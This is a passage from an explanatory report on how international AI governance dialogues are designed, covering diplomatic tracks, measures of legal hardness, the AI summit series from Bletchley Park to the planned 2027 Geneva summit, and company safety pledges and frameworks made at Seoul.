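# How international AI governance dialogues and institute networks are designed, and what they produce

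## The forms an international AI dialogue can take

An international AI governance dialogue is one or more meetings where people from several countries discuss the risks and uses of artificial intelligence and what to do about them. Much of the discussion concerns advanced AI, also called frontier AI, meaning general-purpose or specialised systems that match or exceed the most capable systems of the day. Governments convene some dialogues, think tanks and universities convene others, and the companies that build the systems attend many of them. A dialogue can produce a treaty, a page of shared principles, a set of test results or nothing in writing.

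The names of these formats are a poor guide to their design. A "process", a "partnership" and a "network" may work in much the same way, and two "declarations" may differ considerably in weight.

### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats usually classify international talks by who takes part. The US diplomat Joseph Montville began this practice in 1981, when he distinguished "track one", the official work of professional diplomats, from "track two", unofficial contact between members of opposing groups. Practitioners have since added an intermediate category, "track 1.5".

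Suppose two countries share a river and disagree over a dam. Track 1 talks are between officials. The two water ministries send delegations to settle how much water the dam will release each summer, and each delegation speaks for its government. Track 1.5 talks mix officials with private experts. A research institute might invite an engineer from each ministry to a workshop with university hydrologists. The engineers attend in a private capacity, so nothing they say commits their ministries. Track 2 talks involve only private experts. A few retired water ministers and professors might meet to outline a formula for sharing the water, in the hope that officials will read it.

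The Nuclear Threat Initiative cites a US–China dialogue on nuclear weapons as an example of Track 1.5. Two research organisations ran it in turn from 2004 until 2019, and think-tank experts and retired officials met there with serving government and military officials. On AI, *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency, ITU, describes recurring Track 2 meetings between American and Chinese experts. Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Brookings Institution in Washington are among the organisers. Participants have used simulations and tabletop exercises to move from abstract principles to practical questions of risk.

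The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) points out that neither Track 1.5 nor Track 2 dialogues have the official weight of a government-to-government meeting. Participants instead get privacy and the freedom to raise matters that officials cannot or will not discuss. A contributor to the magazine Canadian Government Executive thinks Track 2 should never have been called "diplomacy", because its participants do not represent a state and should not try to.

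The line between Track 1.5 and Track II dialogues is blurry in practice. The National Committee on American Foreign Policy, which convenes such meetings, describes both the same way in *Track I.5 & Track II Diplomacy*, as candid, off-the-record exchanges between officials, former officials and policy specialists. The simplest test is whether a serving official is taking part, but it doesn't account for professors who attend with something close to instructions from their governments.

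### Five design choices

A dialogue's track label describes only who takes part, and does so incompletely. Anyone who sets up a dialogue makes at least five separate choices.

International AI dialogues differ in who takes part. The diplomatic "track" labels, which classify talks by whether the participants are government officials, don't fit AI talks neatly, because companies often take part in their own right rather than as expert advisers. At the Seoul summit of 21–22 May 2024, government leaders issued the Seoul Declaration, while sixteen developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Samsung, signed a separate document, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

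International AI dialogues differ in their entry rule, the test for taking part. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), at Tsinghua and the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, coded fifteen AI instruments and institutions by this rule, among others, in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, a paper mainly about the new organisation that China has proposed. Some bodies ask for shared values. The mostly advanced economies that launched the Global Partnership on AI in 2020 defined it by human rights and democratic values. The coding treats the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy market economies, as having a capability test. The African Union and the Southeast Asian association ASEAN admit by region, while the United Nations and its cultural agency UNESCO are open to any state. The coding labels the summits at Bletchley Park and Seoul, where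 the host government decided whom to invite, as "club".

A dialogue's formality is the amount of permanent structure it keeps between meetings. Guey and colleagues score it from 0 to 5, with one point each for a public charter, a secretariat (permanent staff who prepare meetings, keep records and follow up decisions), a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. The European Union's AI Act gets 5. The Global Partnership and the OECD principles get 4, the network of government AI safety institutes and the UN's new AI bodies get 3, and the two summits get 2. These scores are rough, because a secretariat of two people earns the same point as one of two hundred, and Guey and colleagues had not yet formally tested whether independent coders would agree with them. A dialogue that scores 4 is probably more formal than one that scores 2, but one that scores 3 may not be.

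Few international AI texts are legally binding, meaning that they create obligations under international law. *Governance by Design* (2026) identifies the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, as the first legally binding international AI treaty. Summits and partnerships support discussion but do not lead to binding agreements, according to *State of AI Governance, 2025* (2026), a review by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research centre.

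That leaves the kind of document. It matters because it shows who stands behind the words:

- In a declaration, governments have negotiated the text and put their names to it.
- A co-chairs' summary is a record that the chairs of a meeting issue on their own authority. No state has negotiated or signed it, so it can include points that half the room would have refused to endorse.
- A scientific report has only the authority of its authors and their evidence.
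- A company pledge commits the company alone. The Seoul signatories promised, among other things, to publish what people in the field call a safety framework: a policy on which model capabilities the company treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them.

Some pledges follow a "pledge and review" design, in which each participant sets its own commitment and then reports on it for the others to examine.

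A dialogue can score high on one of these choices and low on another. The Global Partnership on AI has four of the five pieces of machinery but has produced no binding rules. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is binding law but has no secretariat or inspectors of its own.

In practice, some combinations are more common than others. Guey and colleagues code four bodies as screening members by values, and all four score 3 or 4 for machinery, while the three "clubs" score 1 or 2. The scoring method may explain part of this pattern, since a body that screens its members will nearly always have a defined membership, which earns a point for machinery.

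### How hard is a commitment?

Most international texts need a finer classification than "binding" or "non-binding". *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), a standard reference in international relations, divides the "hardness" of law into three measures.

Obligation means a rule or commitment legally binds the state, so that others may judge its conduct under the general rules and procedures of international law. Precision means the rule unambiguously defines the conduct it requires, authorises or forbids. Delegation means the parties have authorised a third party, such as a court or an agency, to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and possibly make further rules. All three are matters of degree and can vary independently.

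Here is an invented sentence of the kind common in summit declarations:

> We encourage developers of advanced AI to test their models for serious risks before release.

The sentence is low on all three measures. The word "encourage" creates no duty. The sentence doesn't specify which developers, tests or risks it covers, so a government could claim that almost any conduct is consistent with it. Nobody is responsible for deciding whether a test was good enough.

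A first rewrite moves the sentence out of the declaration and into a treaty:

> Each Party shall require every developer in its territory to test any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations for its ability to help make biological weapons, and to give the results to the national regulator at least 30 days before release.

Obligation is now high. The word "shall" helps, but it would not be enough alone, because legal obligation depends on whether the states intended to bind themselves. The UN General Assembly, for example, often words its declarations as firm duties although it has no formal power to legislate. Precision is also higher, since the text now names a threshold, a risk, a recipient and a deadline. Delegation is still low because each government judges its own compliance. Abbott and colleagues describe the 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as having this same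 combination of high obligation, high precision and low delegation.

The second rewrite keeps that text and adds one more sentence:

> A Technical Committee elected by the Parties shall decide whether a test satisfies this article, and its decisions shall bind the Parties.

All three measures are now high, as they are for the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, where an outside tribunal can rule on what the text means. An elected committee is both machinery and delegation, but a secretariat that only books rooms and keeps minutes is machinery with no delegated authority.

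Drafters can also mix the levels. If the first rewrite were put back into a declaration, with "should" in place of "shall", it would be precise but not binding. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act, an accord on security and cooperation in Europe, had roughly that form, and its signatories made clear that they did not intend it to be legally binding. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which prepared the ground for the Montreal Protocol two years later, is instead binding but vague. The Council of Europe's AI convention looks closer to this second pattern. *Governance by Design* describes it as a framework convention, in which the parties accept very general principles and carry them out through their domestic laws.

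A treaty can also commit states to less than its binding form suggests. States may make a duty conditional, as in the UN climate convention, which requires action on greenhouse gases only after each party has considered its own development priorities and circumstances. They may also include an escape clause. Most arms control agreements let a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. If the invented article said "taking into account its national circumstances" after "Each Party shall", it would still be binding but would require much less.

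Abbott and colleagues deliberately exclude a rule's content and compliance with it from their definition of hardness, so a hard rule need not be strict or effective. If the definition included compliance, nobody could ask whether hard law improves it. They also warn that a precise rule can constrain less than a vague one. Drivers who normally travel at 50 miles an hour might slow to 40 if a sign tells them to drive slowly, whereas a limit of 55 would change nothing. The invented AI article has the same weakness. A developer that would have tested for ten dangers under the vague sentence might test only for biological weapons under the precise one.

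### A crowded field

In spring 2023, three founders of OpenAI proposed a single international body to oversee the most powerful AI, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the UN Secretary-General soon supported the idea. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) instead predicted a patchwork of institutions, which is closer to what has happened so far.

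A regime complex is a set of overlapping institutions that govern the same broad issue, with no hierarchy among them. The political scientists Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term in 2004 in a study of plant genetic resources. Two bodies in a regime complex may publish different guidance on the same AI model, with no higher authority to decide which prevails. A government that dislikes one forum's direction can take its proposal to another. Geith's *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex* measures such a complex by its scale, diversity, density and hierarchy.

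The field of international AI governance has grown quickly. Before the first AI summit, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, listed six main international efforts: the OECD, the Global Partnership, the G7 group of large advanced economies, the ITU and two standards organisations. They found some work on consensus and standards, but little on implementation support, oversight or certification. In October 2023, Global Partners Digital (2023), a human rights organisation, counted more broadly and found more than 50 active international initiatives, nearly a quarter of them from within the UN system.

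The most recent count is about twice as high. Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg coded more than a hundred institutions in a 2025 paper, according to Guey and colleagues, who add that its coverage ends before the newest bodies appeared. The earlier count was of initiatives rather than institutions, so the difference does not show that the field doubled. Both numbers are large given how little binding law governments have agreed on AI. Geith and his co-authors also found that the institutions are concentrated in Europe and that many of them do similar jobs.

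### The seven cases

The cases below are a small part of that field. Only the last row involves treaty law.

| Case | Started | Participants | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | November 2023 | Governments, companies and civil society groups, at the host's invitation | None |
| Company pledges at Seoul and reports under the G7 code | G7 code October 2023; Seoul pledges May 2024 | AI developers | None |
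| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (until December 2025, International Network of AI Safety Institutes) | November 2024 | Government AI testing institutes and similar offices | None |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance and scientific panel | 2025 | All UN member states in the dialogue; independent scientists on the panel | None |
| Unofficial talks, such as the International Dialogues on AI Safety | October 2023 (first of the International Dialogues) | Scientists, former officials and policy specialists | None |
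| Official US–China talks on AI | May 2024 | The two governments | None |
| Council of Europe convention and World AI Cooperation Organization | Convention opened September 2024; organisation announced July 2025 | States that choose to join | Binding on the states that become parties, once in force |

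## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to Geneva

The AI summits are a series of international meetings that began at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Governments have since met in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and Switzerland will host the fifth summit in June 2027. The series has no charter or secretariat, so each summit depends heavily on its host government.

### What the host decides

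The summits have no fixed procedure for choosing a host. Switzerland announced in June 2025 that it planned to hold a summit in 2027. It prepared the event in close contact with India, which was to host first, and covered the cost from its existing budget and outside contributions, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *AI Summit 2027* (2026). In New Delhi in February 2026, President Guy Parmelin announced the Geneva summit.

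The host also draws up the guest list and chooses the name. Swiss officials settled on "Geneva AI Summit" because they thought it suited their country's neutrality, according to ThePrint's *Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights* (2026). Earlier hosts used the name to signal the subject. The British chose "Safety", the French "Action" and the Indians "Impact".

Officials finish most of the closing text before the leaders arrive. Each leader's personal representative, known as a sherpa, negotiates in advance. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that EU governments approved the Paris statement on 6 February 2025, four days before the summit opened. At Bletchley, the UK government issued its own *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) in addition to the declaration that everyone had agreed.

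Britain already had the next two hosts in place at Bletchley, with South Korea to hold a summit within six months and France about a year later, according to SiliconANGLE's *28 countries sign Bletchley Declaration on AI safety* (2023). In the first two closing texts, countries also promised to meet again. The Paris and New Delhi texts do not name the next summit, so the handover to the next host now depends on announcements by the hosts.

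A new summit host takes on no obligations from the previous one. In the Bletchley Declaration, governments resolved to work together through "future international AI Safety Summits", but no later host has used that name.

| Summit | Official name | Main closing text | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined later |
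| Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Seoul Declaration (leaders) | 10 countries and the EU |
| | | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU |
| Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI for People and the Planet | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission at first; a few more later |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | New Delhi Declaration | 89 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund |

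### Bletchley Park and Seoul

The UK government wanted a small meeting on a narrow subject. Its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) limited the scope to frontier AI and the guests to a few countries, companies, academics and civil society groups "who have already done thinking in this area". Matt Clifford, who helped to plan the event, expected around 100 people because of the size of the venue and the wish for a tightly focused meeting, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). The organisations attending were still a mixed group, including the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Algorithmic Justice League and the Carnegie Endowment, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023).

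Every government at the summit signed the declaration. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries, including the United States and China, plus the European Union. New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024. A smaller group of leaders met on the second day and agreed on a separate statement on safety testing. A minister told the UK Parliament that the UK had also commissioned a scientific report on frontier AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

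South Korea and the United Kingdom organised the Seoul summit. It kept the first summit's separate meetings of leaders and ministers but reversed their order. On 21 May the leaders of ten countries and the EU met online and adopted the Seoul Declaration, with an attached Statement of Intent on the science of AI safety. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) lists the ten countries as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Ministers from a wider group met the next day. The Asia Business Daily reported that 22 people from companies, universities and civil society joined them, including representatives of Samsung, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Sixteen companies also made their own safety pledges at the summit.

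The ministers' statement was the more specific result of the two-day summit. In it, governments agreed to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be unacceptable without safeguards, and to develop safety tests that work across borders, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

It was also the first summit text that some earlier participants did not sign. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists 27 countries and the EU, including Mexico and New Zealand, which had not been at Bletchley. It does not list China, Brazil or Ireland, which had all signed at Bletchley. It isn't clear that they refused. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) states that Seoul brought together the same participants as Bletchley, which would mean all three attended, but this cannot be exact because Mexico and New Zealand were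 new.

### Two refusals in Paris

France abandoned the small format for the AI Action Summit, which it chaired jointly with India and which drew people from more than 100 countries. The preparation was also broader, with a working group on AI governance that met for seven months beforehand with 29 states, 6 international organisations, 7 technology companies and 10 civil society organisations, according to its chairs, Singh and Verdier, in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*.

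The closing statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries (counting the Vatican), the European Union and the African Union Commission as signatories. Others joined afterwards, and the published totals differ slightly. Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* gives 63 signatories, 61 of them countries, while HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64. Like the texts of earlier summits, the statement covers only civil uses of AI, according to a note in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025).

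Six of the 28 Bletchley countries are missing from the Canadian list: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States. The last two declined to sign, and some of the other four may have been among the late signatories.

Britain gave at least a partial explanation. A government spokesperson complained that the statement offered too little of practical use on global governance, HRD reported. A spokesperson for Prime Minister Keir Starmer told Reuters that Britain would "only ever sign up to initiatives that are in the UK’s national interest". The United States offered no immediate explanation.

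The best evidence for the American position is the New Delhi text, which the same administration endorsed a year later. The Paris signatories made it a priority to avoid market concentration and to make AI "sustainable for people and the planet". They also called for a global reflection on AI that included human rights and gender equality, and reaffirmed their commitment to start a UN dialogue and scientific panel on AI. The New Delhi text contains none of that language and instead refers to respect for national sovereignty and supports voluntary measures led by industry. This suggests that Washington objected to the Paris statement's social and environmental priorities, its support for UN processes, or both, though it had other reasons to agree in New Delhi. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that India joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance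 on semiconductor supply chains, on the sidelines of the summit, and describes a marked improvement in relations between the two countries.

The same comparison weakens Britain's explanation that the Paris statement had too little substance on global governance, because Britain endorsed the New Delhi text, which had even less. The spokesperson's complaint may have been sincere, but it cannot be the whole reason Britain refused to sign in Paris.

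### Who endorsed the New Delhi text

About 118 countries took part in the AI Impact Summit, according to Millennium Post's *AI for All*. The number that endorsed its declaration differs from one report to the next, mostly because governments kept joining:

- On 21 February 2026 there were 86 countries and two international organisations, as The National's *New global AI declaration* (2026) reported.
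- By 24 February, Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had brought the total from 88 to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).
- The copy on the site of the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) has 87 countries, because it includes Bangladesh but not the other two. It identifies the two organisations as the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

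The final figure is therefore 89 countries and two organisations. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) counts 89 countries and the EU but leaves out the agricultural fund.

All G7 members endorsed the New Delhi declaration, as did China, Russia, Iran and Cuba. Of the 28 Bletchley countries, only Nigeria and Türkiye are not on the list of endorsers. South Africa, Thailand and the African Union Commission signed in Paris but are not on it. If the attendance figure is right, nearly thirty countries came to New Delhi but did not endorse the declaration.

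The total number of signatories has grown, but many countries have signed some declarations and not others. Only eighteen countries appear on all four lists, using the ministers' statement for Seoul and the Canadian list for Paris. The late Paris signatories could raise that number slightly. The United States, the United Kingdom and China are not among the eighteen. The United States and China have signed the same summit declaration only twice, at Bletchley and in New Delhi.

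### From safety to action to impact

Those two declarations have very little in common. At Bletchley, governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or unintentional. They were particularly concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology, and loss of control over systems that do not follow human intent. They set an agenda of building a shared scientific understanding of the risks and developing national policies in response. The declaration also covers development and the digital divide, but gives them less weight than frontier risk.

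In Seoul the official aims became "safety, innovation and inclusivity". Safety was now only one of three, but the ministers' work on risk thresholds was more concrete than anything in the Bletchley text.

In Paris the signatories adopted six priorities: access to AI, openness and trust, innovation, the future of work, sustainability, and international governance. They announced a platform for public-interest AI projects and welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, to be run with the International Energy Agency. In the single short paragraph on safety, they commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. The only risks they promised to keep addressing were those to "information integrity", such as disinformation.

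The New Delhi Declaration has seven pillars, which the Indian hosts called chakras. They cover access to AI resources, economic growth, secure and trusted AI, science, social empowerment, skills, and energy efficiency. The words "safety" and "risk" do not appear in the text. The closest passage is about the importance of "security in AI systems". "Voluntary" appears ten times, and the governments mostly "take note of" or "recognize" initiatives rather than commit to action. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that the declaration contained no concrete commitments.

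A summit's closing text does not cover everything that happens there. Fortune reported that in New Delhi, Indian and foreign companies also endorsed two voluntary New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The most advanced systems were therefore still part of the programme, though they no longer appeared in what governments were willing to sign together.

Host priorities explain much of the change. Before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues observed that each summit's main focus had largely followed the host's national interests. The longer guest list probably mattered too. A government with no companies that build frontier models has more reason to care about access to computing power than about risk thresholds, and most of the countries that joined after Seoul are in that position. The two influences are hard to separate because the hosts who chose broader subjects also invited more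 countries.

### Proposals for a more permanent series

The paper by Velasco and colleagues is the most detailed proposal for redesigning the summit series. It appeared as a preprint in January 2026, but its 30 contributors, many of them from the University of Oxford, wrote it before the Paris summit. They thought the informal format had worked well but expected it to become less reliable as rival forums multiplied and governments with less expertise in advanced AI took over as hosts. They therefore proposed adding a moderate amount of formal structure.

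| Element | Options | Recommendation | Main trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Fixed rotation; bidding; rotation between regions; joint hosting | Bidding within a regional rotation, settled two years ahead | Bidders arrive committed and funded, but rich countries have an advantage |
| Secretariat | Host-run coordination; small standing team; independent permanent office | Small standing team that can grow | A permanent office keeps better records but costs money and reduces flexibility |
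| Participants | Host's choice; fixed criteria; core members plus guests; all states | A core group and an open stream | Small groups reach agreement more easily; large groups have more legitimacy |
| Agenda | Host alone; parallel workstreams; three successive hosts together; steering committee | Three successive hosts work to a shared plan | Continuity leaves each host less room to respond to events |
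| Frequency | Yearly, with working groups between; about every six months; yearly, with an interim meeting | Yearly, with an interim meeting | Frequent meetings keep pace with the technology but strain smaller governments |

The proposal separates a core group from an open stream. (The paper calls them "tracks", but they are unrelated to the diplomatic tracks.) The core group would deal only with the governance of advanced AI. Members would qualify by criteria such as national AI capability, legal authority over leading developers, concentration of talent, or relevant regulation. Velasco and colleagues suggested sixteen possible members: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, the United Arab Emirates, the European Union and five of its member states (France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands). Leading AI companies would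 also take part, perhaps as observers. In the open stream, a wider set of countries would discuss how AI can serve the public interest, and the host would choose the agenda.

This design would keep the original subject on the agenda when the host changes. France could have held its sessions on work and culture in the open stream while the core group continued with risk thresholds. Velasco and colleagues also advised governments to focus any political declaration on the core group's subject. The drawback is a two-tier summit in which sixteen participants choose the hosts and control the main agenda, so governments outside the core group could reasonably question why they should attend.

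Staffing the secretariat raises a related problem of trust. An existing organisation could provide staff quickly, but China does not belong to the OECD, which has the most obvious experience. Velasco and colleagues recommended regular contact with the UN and the network of government testing institutes, but similarly warned that if a summit relied too heavily on the network, it might drive away China, which was not a member.

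They also knew that the series would be holding summits before it had an institution to run them. Countries usually found an organisation by treaty first, and its secretariat then convenes the meetings, as the UN climate convention's does. Starting with the summits kept early costs low, but governments that now want a secretariat would have to negotiate one among participants who are used to working without it.

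The recommendations are less precise about who would decide. Velasco and colleagues favoured three successive hosts working together on the agenda, but they also proposed that a steering committee of core members set the core group's agenda, and that each host keep final authority over what its summit produces. A host that disagreed with the committee could presumably still write the closing text it wanted, which is the problem the committee was meant to solve.

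### The informal format after Paris and New Delhi

Velasco and colleagues credited the series with covering a subject that no other forum specialised in, meeting regularly without a formal structure, and pushing governments and companies to act. They based this assessment on two summits, and some of them were judging their own work. Henry de Zoete had led the British preparations for Bletchley and was Britain's co-lead negotiator for Seoul, while Bengio led the scientific report that the paper counts among the achievements. Their involvement gave them unusual knowledge of how the summits worked, but it is also a reason to test their verdict against later events.

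The claim that the summits have a distinct subject no longer holds. By New Delhi, access, skills, jobs and energy filled the declaration, and many other bodies already discuss these subjects. The summits lost their distinct subject because their format was informal, and nothing obliged France or India to continue what Britain and South Korea had begun. Velasco and colleagues saw this danger, writing when the French programme was already known.

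The summits have also become less frequent. Seoul came six and a half months after Bletchley, Paris almost nine months after Seoul, and New Delhi a year after Paris. Geneva will come sixteen months after New Delhi. The paper described a meeting every six months as current practice and warned that it could exhaust the organisers, so some slowing was sensible. But the intervals are now longer than under the schedule the paper preferred, an annual summit with an interim meeting.

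Velasco and colleagues also valued how each summit built on the last. The Paris signatories at least acknowledged the work of Bletchley and Seoul. The New Delhi Declaration has no reference to any earlier summit.

Yet the informal format makes it easy for countries to return after a disagreement, an advantage the paper did not discuss. The United States and Britain did not endorse the Paris statement, but both endorsed the New Delhi one twelve months later. They had no membership to give up and no readmission to negotiate. A body with a charter might have turned a disagreement about one text into a lasting split.

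Host control also widened participation. Attendees at a workshop described in the Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026) said that civil society groups from Africa, Asia and Latin America were present in New Delhi in a way they had not been at earlier summits. A rule that reserved the main decisions for sixteen AI powers would have made such broad participation harder.

A core group might have helped a little to prevent the refusals in Paris, since a short text on advanced AI alone would have spared the United States the language on sustainability and market concentration. But both refusing governments would have been core members, and a disagreement inside a group of sixteen does more damage than one among sixty. Velasco and colleagues conceded that sustained political will would matter more than any particular design, and that the early successes might owe more to determined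 heads of government than to the flexible format. Paris and New Delhi support these concessions better than they support their praise for the flexible format, because the format stayed almost the same across four summits while the results followed the priorities of the hosts and the largest powers.

### Geneva in 2027 and the Emirates in 2028

The fifth summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 at Palexpo, an exhibition centre in Geneva. Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Switzerland's priorities are to seize the opportunities of AI for prosperity and to promote its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". Safety has thus returned to the official description, alongside prosperity. Fabiola Gianotti, who directed the particle physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, will help shape the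 programme and recruit senior participants as the government's delegate. The preparatory events, called Road to Geneva, are open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society.

Officials and outside experts held a roundtable on the 2027 Geneva summit on 1 April 2026, and an open call drew 55 written submissions, according to Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available* (2026). The organisers sent their synthesis to the government two weeks later and cautioned that it was not a representative survey.

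The Swiss are also thinking about the weakness that Velasco and colleagues identified. At an online workshop in May 2026, Swiss officials discussed how to give the series more continuity and institutionalise it without duplicating the UN's dialogue on AI, according to the Global Network Initiative. The workshop's 65 or so participants wanted a public register of commitments, with a named owner and a deadline for each, as well as reviews between summits and some independent monitoring. They also asked for travel funding and visa help, since many of the groups they wanted to attend cannot afford the trip to Geneva. A register would suit the Seoul commitments far better than the New Delhi text, which contains few promises to record.

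The plans Switzerland published in August contain no register, secretariat or membership rule, but coordination between hosts has improved. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, and Parmelin has said that Switzerland looks forward to working with it, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). Together with India's help in the Swiss preparations, this comes close to the arrangement of past, present and future hosts that Velasco and colleagues proposed, but without the shared agenda. The Emirates also have about two years' notice, as the group recommended. Japan has expressed interest in hosting a later summit.

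## Company pledges at Seoul and company reports under the G7 code

AI companies have made two main sets of voluntary promises through international dialogues. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which set a deadline, but nobody was assigned to monitor them. The other is the code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that the G7 issued in October 2023 as part of its Hiroshima AI Process. Organisations that want to show how they follow the code answer a standing questionnaire from the OECD, which publishes their answers online.

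### What the companies promised in Seoul

The Seoul text has three promised outcomes, divided into eight numbered commitments. The full wording is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an online archive of AI policy documents. Each company promised to:

- assess and manage the risks of its frontier models, which includes setting thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable and planning what to do if a model reaches them;
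- make itself accountable for this work by assigning roles, responsibilities and enough resources;
- tell the public how it is carrying out the commitments, and give trusted bodies such as its home government the details that are too sensitive to publish.

The most demanding promise is not to develop or deploy a model at all if the company cannot bring the model's risks below its thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government only "as appropriate", so it also decides whether the promise ever applies. The signatories kept the right to change their approach as the science develops, as long as they explain the change in public.

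By the measures that Abbott and colleagues apply to legal texts, the pledge imposes no legal obligation and delegates no authority. Its one precise term is that each signatory had to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the Paris summit of 10–11 February 2025. Nvidia, the developer Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February, according to MLex (2025). They brought the number of signatories to 20 and had three days to comply.

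The British government already had some reason to doubt voluntary promises. Four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had not yet given the UK's testing institute the promised access. Computer Weekly raised this with the responsible ministry for its article *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* and asked when the ministry would push for mandatory commitments. The ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

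### How many companies published a framework

Around the time of the Paris summit, eleven of the 20 signatories had published a safety policy, including one from xAI that was still a draft. The count comes from an early version of *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list by METR, the nonprofit that introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. That version is undated, but it must come from shortly after 7 February, because it includes the four late signatories and not Nvidia's framework, and METR had twelve frameworks to compare by March.

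METR's count was still twelve in December 2025. Six signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. METR also left out IBM, which had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, whose framework covered AI that runs on its devices. The number may have risen in 2026, since European and Californian rules now give large developers a legal reason to write a safety framework.

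The timing suggests that the pledge changed what some companies did. In September 2024, four companies had a safety framework, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). There were twelve in March 2025 and still twelve in December 2025. A sharp rise around the deadline, followed by no growth, is hard to explain unless the deadline mattered.

The pledge can account for at most eight of the twelve frameworks. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit, and OpenAI followed that December. Google DeepMind and Magic also had frameworks by September 2024, and Magic wrote its own before it signed any pledge. Some of the other eight companies might have published later without a pledge, perhaps in response to regulation, so the safest conclusion is that the deadline led them to publish sooner.

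### What the frameworks contain

OpenAI's framework, for example, sets two levels of dangerous capability in biology and chemistry. A model reaches "High" if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and OpenAI must then have strong safeguards in place before release. It reaches "Critical" if, for instance, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. At that level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well.

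Not every company's document has this structure. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve documents. All describe safeguards for deployment and some form of accountability, but only nine set capability thresholds, which were central to the Seoul promise. Cohere's framework focuses more on harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination than on catastrophic risks.

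Nine frameworks set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. The Seoul pledge covered both, but only six companies had both in writing: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

METR recorded whether a framework contains each element. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI tried to measure how much the same twelve documents commit their companies to do. They turned established practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance into 65 weighted criteria. They then scored each company on each criterion and published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores.

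Their ideal framework begins with a risk tolerance, the greatest risk the company will accept, expressed as the probability and severity of harm. The company then pairs a measurable sign of danger with a measurable level of protection. In a hypothetical example, if more than half of untrained testers can complete a dangerous laboratory procedure with the model's help, the model's filters must block 99.9 per cent of expert attempts to get that help. A company that cannot reach the required protection pauses development or deployment until it can.

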